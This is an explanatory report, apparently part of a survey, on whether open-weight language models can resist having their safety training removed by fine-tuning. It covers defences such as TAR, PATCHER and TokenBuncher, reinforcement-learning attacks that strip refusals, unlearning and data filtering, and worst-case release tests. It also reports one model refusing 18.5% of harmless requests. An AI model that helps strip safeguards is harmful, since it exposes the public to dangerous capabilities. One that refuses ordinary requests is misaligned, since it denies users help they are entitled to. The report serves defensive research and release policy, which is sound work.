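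The team applied SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million parameters, then measured the resources needed to restore normal training. For factors of 100,000, one million and ten million, this required about four, six and ten times as many parameters. At the highest factor, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The overhead rose faster than expected from the formula, because high values in many layers compound one another, but someone with an ordinary graphics card could still do the training. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a tenfold increase would seriously hinder most people, though not a government.

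The result applies to more than SpecDef. A second theorem shows that, in standard networks with bounded inputs, curvature can rise without limit only through the weight matrices. Any existing or future method that slows fine-tuning by raising curvature can therefore be countered in the same way. Rosati and colleagues say that methods that flatten the loss instead are even easier to defeat.

The theorem does not cover defences that do something other than slow down training, such as never teaching the model dangerous knowledge. The team also suggests tying models to approved hardware or running them in encrypted form. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls research on mathematically verifiable safety limits promising, but notes that nobody has demonstrated such limits at the scale of frontier models.

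### Longer rehearsals

A weakness of TAR is that each update needs a fresh simulated attack, so long attacks become too expensive to rehearse. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method called PATCHER. It simulates an attack of several hundred steps, records the total change in the weights as a vector $\delta$, and reuses that vector for up to a thousand updates. The loss is

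$$\alpha\,L(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss on safe answers. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as it is and after the recorded attack. Rehearsing 300 steps gave much better protection than rehearsing 50, but beyond that the gains shrank.

The table shows the share of harmful answers to one set of requests after an attack on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In the first column, the attacker's harmful examples came from the same source as those in PATCHER's rehearsals, and in the other two they came from other sources.

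| Defence | Same source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER worked well against the kind of data used in its training but hardly at all against the third source. Its protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Real attackers choose their own data, so the last column is probably the best guide to what a developer could expect.

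TAR came last here, although it was one of the stronger older methods in the tests by Rosati and colleagues and in *TamperBench*, so rankings evidently depend on the model, the settings and the kind of safeguard. Vaccine and TAR also left the model more harmful than ordinary safety training did. The same figures would result whether stronger alignment helped the attacker, as in West and Aydin's paradox, or the defences made the model less safe to begin with.

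### Attacks by reinforcement learning

Nearly all of these defences prepare a model to resist supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies harmful answers for the model to imitate. With reinforcement learning, the attacker needs only harmful requests and an automatic score for the model's own answers. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on three models, using roughly equal computing power. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The last column shows accuracy on questions that require dangerous specialist knowledge and have an openly malicious purpose.

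| Attack | Harmful answers | School mathematics | Dangerous specialist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 89% | 15% |
| Supervised, low learning rate | 30% | 88% | 30% |
| Supervised, medium | 66% | 33% | 52% |
| Supervised, high | 68% | 49% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 79% | 89% | 65% |

The supervised attacks either left the model fairly safe or badly damaged its mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning made the model more harmful than any supervised attack did, and left its mathematical ability intact. One plausible reason is that the model trains on its own answers, so little else has to change. Loss of ability is therefore a less reliable safeguard than the supervised experiments suggest.

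Defences built to stop supervised attacks hardly helped against reinforcement learning. RepNoise reduced harmfulness after reinforcement learning by 2.7% and CTRAP by 10.1%. Feng and colleagues say this is because reinforcement learning is less predictable, so a defender can't easily simulate it.

Their own defence, TokenBuncher, takes away what reinforcement learning needs. In a common version of the method, the model writes several answers to each request, and each answer $i$ with score $R_i$ receives the value

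$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores. Training makes answers with a high value more likely. If the model always gives the same answer, no answer scores above the average and there is nothing to learn from. TokenBuncher therefore trains the model to have very low entropy on harmful requests. Feng and colleagues prove that the attacker's gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the entropy, so cutting entropy to a hundredth lowers this ceiling to a tenth.

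TokenBuncher also adds a little random noise to the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. The noise has almost no effect in normal use, but an attack that makes unlikely tokens more likely also amplifies the noise, which turns the answers into gibberish. The method combines anchoring with self-destruction. It reduced harmfulness after reinforcement learning by 52.4% and lowered scores on ordinary tasks by 0.3%.

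A defence that works against one kind of attack may make a model more vulnerable to another. Huang, Chen and Dong found that models trained on narrower safe answers lose their safety faster under supervised fine-tuning, and TokenBuncher makes answers to harmful requests as narrow as possible. Feng and colleagues suggest combining TokenBuncher with a defence against supervised attacks, such as SEAM.

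Other proposals from the second half of 2026 have different goals. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to prevent a released model from later acquiring a chosen ability, even from clean data, rather than to preserve refusals. *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes deceiving people who try to remove a model's safeguards.

### Whom a delay would stop

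People who work on these defences can reply that a delay is useful even if it can't stop an expert. Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to remove the safeguards, from security, where somebody is. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents won't search for the learning rate at which a defence fails. Slowing the loss of refusals could protect that business and its users and help a developer show that it took reasonable care.

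*TamperBench* offers some evidence that training can protect models against weak or accidental harmful fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, which resembles an accident more than a determined attack. After they tuned the Booster defence against it, harmfulness on Qwen3 8B was 0.07 instead of 0.56. TAR reduced harmfulness less on Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 0.39 to 0.22. Under a full-strength attack, the tuned models all reached at least 0.82. Another defence, CRL, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not help against malicious attacks.

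The case that training can stop unskilled attackers is weaker. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the obstacle would have to be skill or data rather than money. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that skill is disappearing as a barrier too, because an attacker can get engineering help from another AI model. Casper and colleagues also report that people have already published thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. An attacker can download one of these instead of fine-tuning a model.

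An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources.

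## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out work better?

TAR, RepNoise and most similar defences start with a model that already has dangerous knowledge and try to stop fine-tuning from bringing it out. A developer could instead try to make sure the knowledge is not there. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject as well as stop it refusing, and the attack cost would be roughly

$$C \approx r + k,$$

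where $r$ is the cost of removing refusals and $k$ is the cost of teaching the missing knowledge. For an ordinary aligned model $k$ is close to zero, because the model learned the subject in pre-training.

Developers have two ways to raise $k$. Filtering removes text on the dangerous subject before the model trains on it. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of the subject, and it takes far less compute than filtering because it needs no new pre-training.

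### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

A simple unlearning method called GradDiff uses two collections of text, one on the dangerous subject and one on other things. Its loss is

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}.$$

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the dangerous text, while the second term preserves the model's other abilities. Other methods, such as RMU, scramble the activations that the dangerous text produces, much as circuit breakers do.

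Rosati and colleagues also tested how fast an attacker can train several unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table again gives the average number of steps needed at each learning rate to score about 60% on their biology test, WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Score at start | Slowest rate | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
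| RMU | 26% | not in 510 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | not in 510 | 40 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 23% | not in 510 | 70 | 50 |

At ten times the slowest rate, the ELM model rose from below chance to 62% in about 23 steps. The undefended model, which started at 48%, took about 20 steps to reach the same score, so unlearning added only about three steps to the attack. Some of the ELM model's rise may reflect test-taking skill, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

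Relearning is fast partly because unlearning leaves the weights close to their original values, which encode the knowledge. Moving them further would damage the model's other abilities.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a more direct sign that the knowledge survives. They used circuit breakers to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, and the suppression quickly wore off. Text unrelated to biology could hardly have taught the model the missing answers, so the answers must still have been in the weights. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning may only wrap an ability that remains intact.

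### Filtering before training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never learned the subject would be harder to attack. They pre-trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were for annealing, a phase that used more instructional and specialist text. One model trained on all the data, and the others on filtered versions of it.

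Their filter first searched the training documents for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked the rest and rejected those it classified as being about the dangerous subject. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

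For most of the two main filtered models' pre-training, the team used the keyword search alone and dropped every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. In the annealing data, the keyword search alone removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared almost half of the documents the search had flagged. Much of the text dropped from pre-training was therefore probably harmless. Even so, the filtered models showed no overall loss of ability outside biology.

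The team made two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio to measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second had 1,076 questions, and the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout and were more than ten times as resistant as the post-training defences. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text didn't change their scores. Attacks that disturbed the models' internal states worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the stricter version, perhaps because they taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

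This is much better than any result for unlearning, but the attack was still small. It took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and its 305 million tokens were less than 0.06% of the amount used in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data, not computing power, to be the attacker's main obstacle. WMDP's questions and datasets reportedly cost more than $200,000, and assembling genuinely dangerous material might take more expertise. It is unclear how much of that material an attacker would need.

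The models were also weak. The team stopped training at 550 billion tokens, when the unfiltered model scored 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. That is only slightly more than always picking the longest answer would score, so even the unfiltered model may have known little about the subject. None of the models had formal instruction training. A multiple-choice test also does not measure whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous project.

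Results from other models are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who also greatly reduced knowledge of biological risks through filtering, and Wallace and colleagues, who found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Developers often don't publish how much text they removed or how much computation they used for filtering, so it's hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

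It is also unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. They tend to learn more from each example, so a few documents that the filter misses could matter more. Models can sometimes infer a fact from scattered information even when no single piece states it, and a filter that checks documents one at a time would miss this. A developer may discover such a failure only after a long and expensive training run.

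O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their defence by adding documents with false information about biology, written by another language model. These seemed to slow relearning slightly but often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects that the documents still familiarised the models with the subject, which helped them guess, and that the unconnected falsehoods did not form a coherent false belief.

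### When the answer is in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

With circuit breakers added, filtered models failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. The two defences complement each other, since filtering withstands fine-tuning and circuit breakers withstand supplied text. However, no combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then included the abstract with each question.

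O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document for a model can also read it without the model's help. This is a fair reply for a weak model that only extracts an answer from a paragraph. It is less reassuring for a capable model, which could search hundreds of papers and explain to someone who could not have followed them how their findings fit together.

A company that hosts its own model could benefit from this weakness by keeping sensitive material in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users.

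### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the pull of general ability

Hacking is a harder case than biology because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to limit hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters. Moonshot announced the model in October 2026 and released its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

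As Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training, its model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's (2026) summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company attributes some of this ability to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and the rest to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

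The company then compared this public version with one trained with the security data left in. Each model had three attempts per task to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the public version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%.

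Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the public version kept 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points). DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, compared with 81% for the public version, so an attacker who wanted the missing ability could download that model instead.

General ability probably explains most of what survived. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how data moves through it and test ideas until one works. Programmers need the same skills to fix bugs, so a filter that removed them would make the model worse at its main task. Moonshot's test also gave the model the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, so success depended less on remembered facts than in a biology quiz. In this respect the test resembles the biology questions that came with the abstract,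 on which filtering gave little protection.

The removal also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. A model trained without such material from the start might have scored lower. The result is a realistic example of what a developer can do with a model it has already built, but it does not test the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues studied.

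The comparison covers the two versions at the end of training, before any fine-tuning by an attacker. As a rough guide, an attacker would need to recover only 9.5 points to match the version with the security data. According to the Reuters story *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, which is more modest than making the model harmless.

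### Putting good behaviour into pre-training

Pre-training also shapes how a model behaves, and developers can try to influence this by removing abusive text or adding examples of good conduct. If the reversion explanation is right and harmful fine-tuning returns a model to its earlier behaviour, this safety pre-training should help by making that earlier behaviour better.

The theory of elasticity only partly supports this, because under that theory a dataset's influence depends on its size, not on when it is used in training. Moving a few thousand safety examples from the end of training to the beginning should achieve nothing, since they would be a tiny share of the data either way. A developer would need enough good examples to make up a substantial share of the pre-training data.

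O'Brien and colleagues tested how well one form of safety pre-training survives later attacks. They used models with fewer than two billion parameters, which Maini and colleagues had pre-trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. After harmful fine-tuning, the filtered models were not consistently more resistant than unfiltered ones. Prompts containing a series of examples also got past the filtered models' safeguards.

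Filtering of this kind can even backfire. Maini and colleagues found that, after safety fine-tuning, some filtered models were easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. Li and colleagues, who found that training on text from 4chan made toxicity easier to suppress, reported similar cases. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it reliably.

These results count against the simplest form of the reversion explanation, in which a model with less bad behaviour in its pre-training data has less to revert to. They are weaker evidence about whether adding good examples helps, because a model trained on little abusive text may not have learned to refuse requests for it. To separate the effects of timing and quantity, researchers could train identical models on the same good examples at different stages and in different amounts, then measure how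 much harmful fine-tuning each one withstands.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering seems to work for dangerous biology but not for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific knowledge is precise, and a model can learn it only from a small share of its training documents. A tendency, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from ordinary text, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

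The same distinction helps to explain why so few examples undo refusal. Ten examples are enough to show a capable model that it should comply, but an attacker who needs the model to learn the contents of a virology course has to supply much more data. The evidence from filtering thus suggests that harmful fine-tuning takes little data mainly because pre-training has usually taught the model most of what the attacker needs, whether or not it has had safety fine-tuning.

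Filtering therefore suits harms that depend on specialised knowledge, especially where the model can do without a whole field. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing work that filtering entire scientific or engineering domains can produce durable safeguards, while filtering narrower scientific topics does not. One possible reason is that a model can fill a small gap using information from the rest of the field. But removing a whole field also makes the model less useful to the many people who work in it for good reasons.

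Filtering works poorly against abuse, fraud and persuasion. A model that can write a convincing letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one, and a model that can argue for a public health campaign can argue for a conspiracy theory. No developer could remove these abilities and still have a useful general model. For these harms, $k$ stays close to zero however carefully the developer filters, so an attacker who has the weights only has to overcome $r$.

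## What this means for releasing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see how people use the model, control who modifies it, or withdraw it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show how much recall matters. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI later published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people downloaded more than three million times a month, and it cannot recall any of those copies.

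A developer also has to choose its defences before releasing the weights. An attacker can then study those defences for years and use methods invented after the release.

Hosted fine-tuning avoids some of these problems because the model stays on the provider's computers. The provider can screen the training data, test and repair the fine-tuned model, and close the account of anyone who misuses it. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences which work during or after fine-tuning need a provider in control. Hosting does not guarantee safety, however. Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through such a service, and other researchers have designed harmful training data that gets past a provider's screening. But a provider that discovers such a gap can close it for every customer at once.

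### Testing what an attacker could make

Some researchers would judge a release by what the model can do after a capable attacker has fine-tuned it. On this view, a developer should ignore refusals when deciding whether to publish. Research cited in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous ability in larger models, so testing only the released version becomes more misleading as models grow.

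OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning tools to train gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

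The team then trained the model to be more skilled as well as more compliant. They trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on hacking with 264 competition challenges. This extra training gives some idea of what an attacker could add to the abilities that removing refusals exposes.

They compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

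The version trained for hacking hardly improved. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, poor tool use and stopping too early, and brief specialised training did little to fix these general weaknesses.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available from open models.

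Wallace and colleagues also listed reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try further pre-training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The result applies only to that model. They warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

Few developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues reviewed ten widely downloaded families of open models from 2025, and only OpenAI's documentation described tests of deliberate tampering. Others may have run such tests without publishing them.

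Thinking Machines, a US company, ran a comparable test in 2026 on its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company published Inkling's full weights and also offered the model for hosted fine-tuning, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes training versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models already give. The test was narrower than OpenAI's, since the company trained the models to comply but does not describe training them to become better at these tasks. It therefore shows what the models could do once they stopped refusing, but is weaker evidence of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

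### Comparing with models already available

Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. Let $c^*$ be a model's dangerous capability after the best fine-tuning an attacker could realistically carry out. A simple measure of what a new model adds is

$$\Delta = c^*_{\text{new}} - \max_j c^*_j,$$

where $j$ runs over the models already available. If $\Delta$ is zero or less, an attacker gains little from the new release. Supporters of open release argue that a developer should publish unless someone shows that $\Delta$ is large enough to matter, because withholding the model would sacrifice real benefits for almost no safety.

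Those benefits include most of the research on this subject. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow refusals are because they could study open weights directly. Open models also let smaller companies compete without training a model from scratch, let hospitals and other organisations keep sensitive data on their own computers, and let people adapt models to languages that large developers neglect. Security teams can run them privately to find flaws in their own software.

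Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how the marginal argument works in practice. Reflection AI compared the biological abilities of Beam, a US open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, with those of 12 other open models. On a test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, Beam came first with 61.0%, but four of the others scored at least 60%, so Beam added very little to what was already available. SecureBio, which made the test, reports that a score of 31% beats the median expert, and Beam scored about twice that.

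Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific background. Each had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for most of the difference. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros are some evidence for that, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped.

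The table compares the three assessments.

| Model | Version tested | Compared with | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Trained to comply, then for skill in biology or hacking | Three open models and o3 | Small added biological risk |
| Inkling | Trained to comply | Existing open models | No material added risk likely |
| Beam (biology) | Refusals in place | 12 open models | No material added risk |

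Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned their own model, gpt-oss, but not the other open models, so their comparison probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss added. The biological tests of Beam compared models with their refusals in place, which could overstate or understate the added risk, depending on which model would gain more from fine-tuning.

The marginal argument has a weakness even when the measurements are good, because small increases compound. Suppose each new release is only 3% more capable than the best existing open model, and every developer considers that too little to matter. After 24 releases, the best open model is $1.03^{24} \approx 2.03$ times as capable as at the start. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk too. Thinking Machines accepts that matching existing models isn't enough by itself, and also considered whether Inkling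 would make harmful abilities easier to use.

Release decisions also depend heavily on whether someone must prove that a model is safe or that it is harmful. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded from chemical and biological tests that openly releasing another model was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes misuse tests as methodologically immature and often opaque. If the tests are poor, failing to find an added risk is weak evidence that there is none, and a rule of releasing weights unless someone proves harm will let some dangerous models through.

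### Holding back the most capable models

The best argument for delaying release while the evidence is uncertain is that a developer can't take weights back after publishing them, so waiting leaves the choice open. CFG, a European think tank, argues for stricter conditions as models become more capable, and says some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiered release.

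Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the Chinese developer Z.AI set out one such scheme in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They recommend a lower capability threshold for open weights than for a hosted model, since nobody can monitor a downloaded copy. A developer would publish a model in full if the risk stayed broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. It would restrict or stage the release if the risk were tolerable only with extra safeguards, and suspend the release if the model crossed a "red line" such as a severe biological or hacking capability. The thresholds could rise as society gets better at withstanding attacks.

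How much time a delay buys depends on other developers. If one company holds its weights back for $d$ months and another publishes a comparable model after $s$ months, the delay gives defenders only

$$\min(d, s)$$

months. A six-month delay buys two months if a rival publishes after two. Delay therefore works best for a developer whose model is well ahead of every other open model, which is also where the marginal argument gives the least support for immediate release.

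Open models have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to the general capability index of Epoch AI, a research group. That gap is about eight points on the index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on hacking. On short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model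 did not get as far.

These figures may make open models look better than they are, or they may soon be out of date. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. AISI also warned that open models might not match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April 2026. Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2 in tests by AISI and its US counterpart but was still far behind the leading US models, The Decoder reports.

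AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. When the gap is four months, delaying publication of the leading open model by two months would lengthen that time by half, provided no one else published first. But researchers, small companies and defenders who rely on open weights would also have to wait, and a few companies would keep control of the most capable systems for longer.

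### Filtering, stages and tracking

Casper and colleagues favour combining several imperfect measures rather than releasing weights immediately or delaying release indefinitely. A developer could filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, which is the most durable known protection for specialised knowledge, then widen access in stages and track modified versions after release.

In a staged release, selected users first get access to a hosted model, then the public does, and the developer releases the weights only if nothing alarming has happened. Thinking Machines suggests adding a stage in which users can fine-tune the hosted model on their own data, so the developer can see what people try to turn it into and still revoke access. The company also wants vetted defenders and safety researchers to get early access so they can patch systems and study weaknesses.

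Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in roughly this way in 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened wider access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives people time to prepare but does not make the final model less capable. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

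Other methods would give users part of a model or a locked copy. A developer can keep some layers on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing portion, and nobody knows how hard it would be to rebuild a larger one. Tying a model to approved hardware needs specialised equipment. Running a model encrypted is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than current leading ones.

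To track versions of a model after its release, a developer can put a watermark in the weights, and researchers can compare two models to infer whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can erase the watermarks that mark a model's output. Tracing the descent of every model on a large hosting site would take millions of comparisons. Where tracking works, it can help a site find and remove harmful versions and help researchers learn which models people misuse, but it can't reach copies on people's own computers.

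### Law and practice in 2026

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, providers of open models that pose such risk must evaluate and adversarially test them, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. Someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

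It is unclear whether someone who does harmful fine-tuning would count as a provider under this rule, because the fine-tuning can remove refusals while leaving a model's knowledge and general ability almost unchanged. In any case, an anonymous person who uploads a modified model is much harder to hold to account than a company that sells one. Concordia AI and Z.AI treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

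US policy has favoured openness, and the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for encouraging open-weight models. Developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines have decided for themselves when a model is safe to publish. The government also tests models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated Kimi K3 with AISI, and The Decoder reports that the model helped with attacks on software without objection.

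In China, a national standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Developers are changing their practices, though unevenly. Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of safeguard in the 2025 documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 and found no mention of any. In 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

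Attackers may not need to fine-tune Chinese open models at all, because the models' refusals were still weak in mid-2026. AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes another evaluation, in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in capability but far behind in safety.

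### What the starting-point claim would change

If safety training is merely easy to remove, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume the model has none. The worst-case tests already rely on this assumption. Even if safety training also reduced the effort an attack takes, as the starting-point claim holds, it would rarely become a liability, because the reduction would rarely matter in practice.

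The cost of an attack can be spread across many users. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. If an attack costs $C$ and $N$ people use the resulting model, the cost per user is $C/N$. A $100 attack with 10,000 users costs one cent per user, and halving the cost would lower that by half a cent.

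A saving would matter more to an attacker who spends millions, like the one Wallace and colleagues imagined. But much of that money would go toward making the model better at biology or hacking, and the contrast explanation gives no reason to think that learning to refuse helps a model learn those subjects faster.

The framework also cites research in which an aligned model could itself supply the harmful examples for an attack, so the attacker would not have to collect them. This does not support the starting-point claim either, because an otherwise identical model without refusals should supply them at least as easily.

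Even if safety training makes later harmful fine-tuning easier, releasing a model without safety training would be a poor response. Anyone could then get an answer to any harmful request the model can handle, without fine-tuning it. Most people who make harmful requests will never fine-tune a model, so refusals still affect them. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests in its own tests. Beam also fails to answer 18.5% of the harmless requests in those tests, which hurts users and is a reason to improve safety training.

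Developers often publish a base model and an aligned version together, and the claim might seem to count against this. With both available, an attacker can start from whichever is easier:

$$C_{\text{both}}(h) = \min\{C(A,h),\, C(B,h)\}.$$

Suppose the aligned model $A$ needs 20 harmful examples to reach some level of harm and the base model $B$ needs 40. An attacker needs only 20 examples whether the developer publishes both models or only the aligned one, so withholding the base model achieves nothing in this case. To make the attacker use 40, the developer would have to withhold the aligned model, which is safer for ordinary users. Withholding the base model increases the number of examples an attacker needs only when the base model is the easier starting point, contrary to the starting-point claim.

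The formula leaves out anything an attacker could learn by comparing the two versions. That may not be much, since Ponkshe and colleagues could not isolate a safety-only part this way. The comparison does help researchers, who needed matching pairs to measure how alignment changes a model's weights and predictions and will need more of them to settle the starting-point claim.

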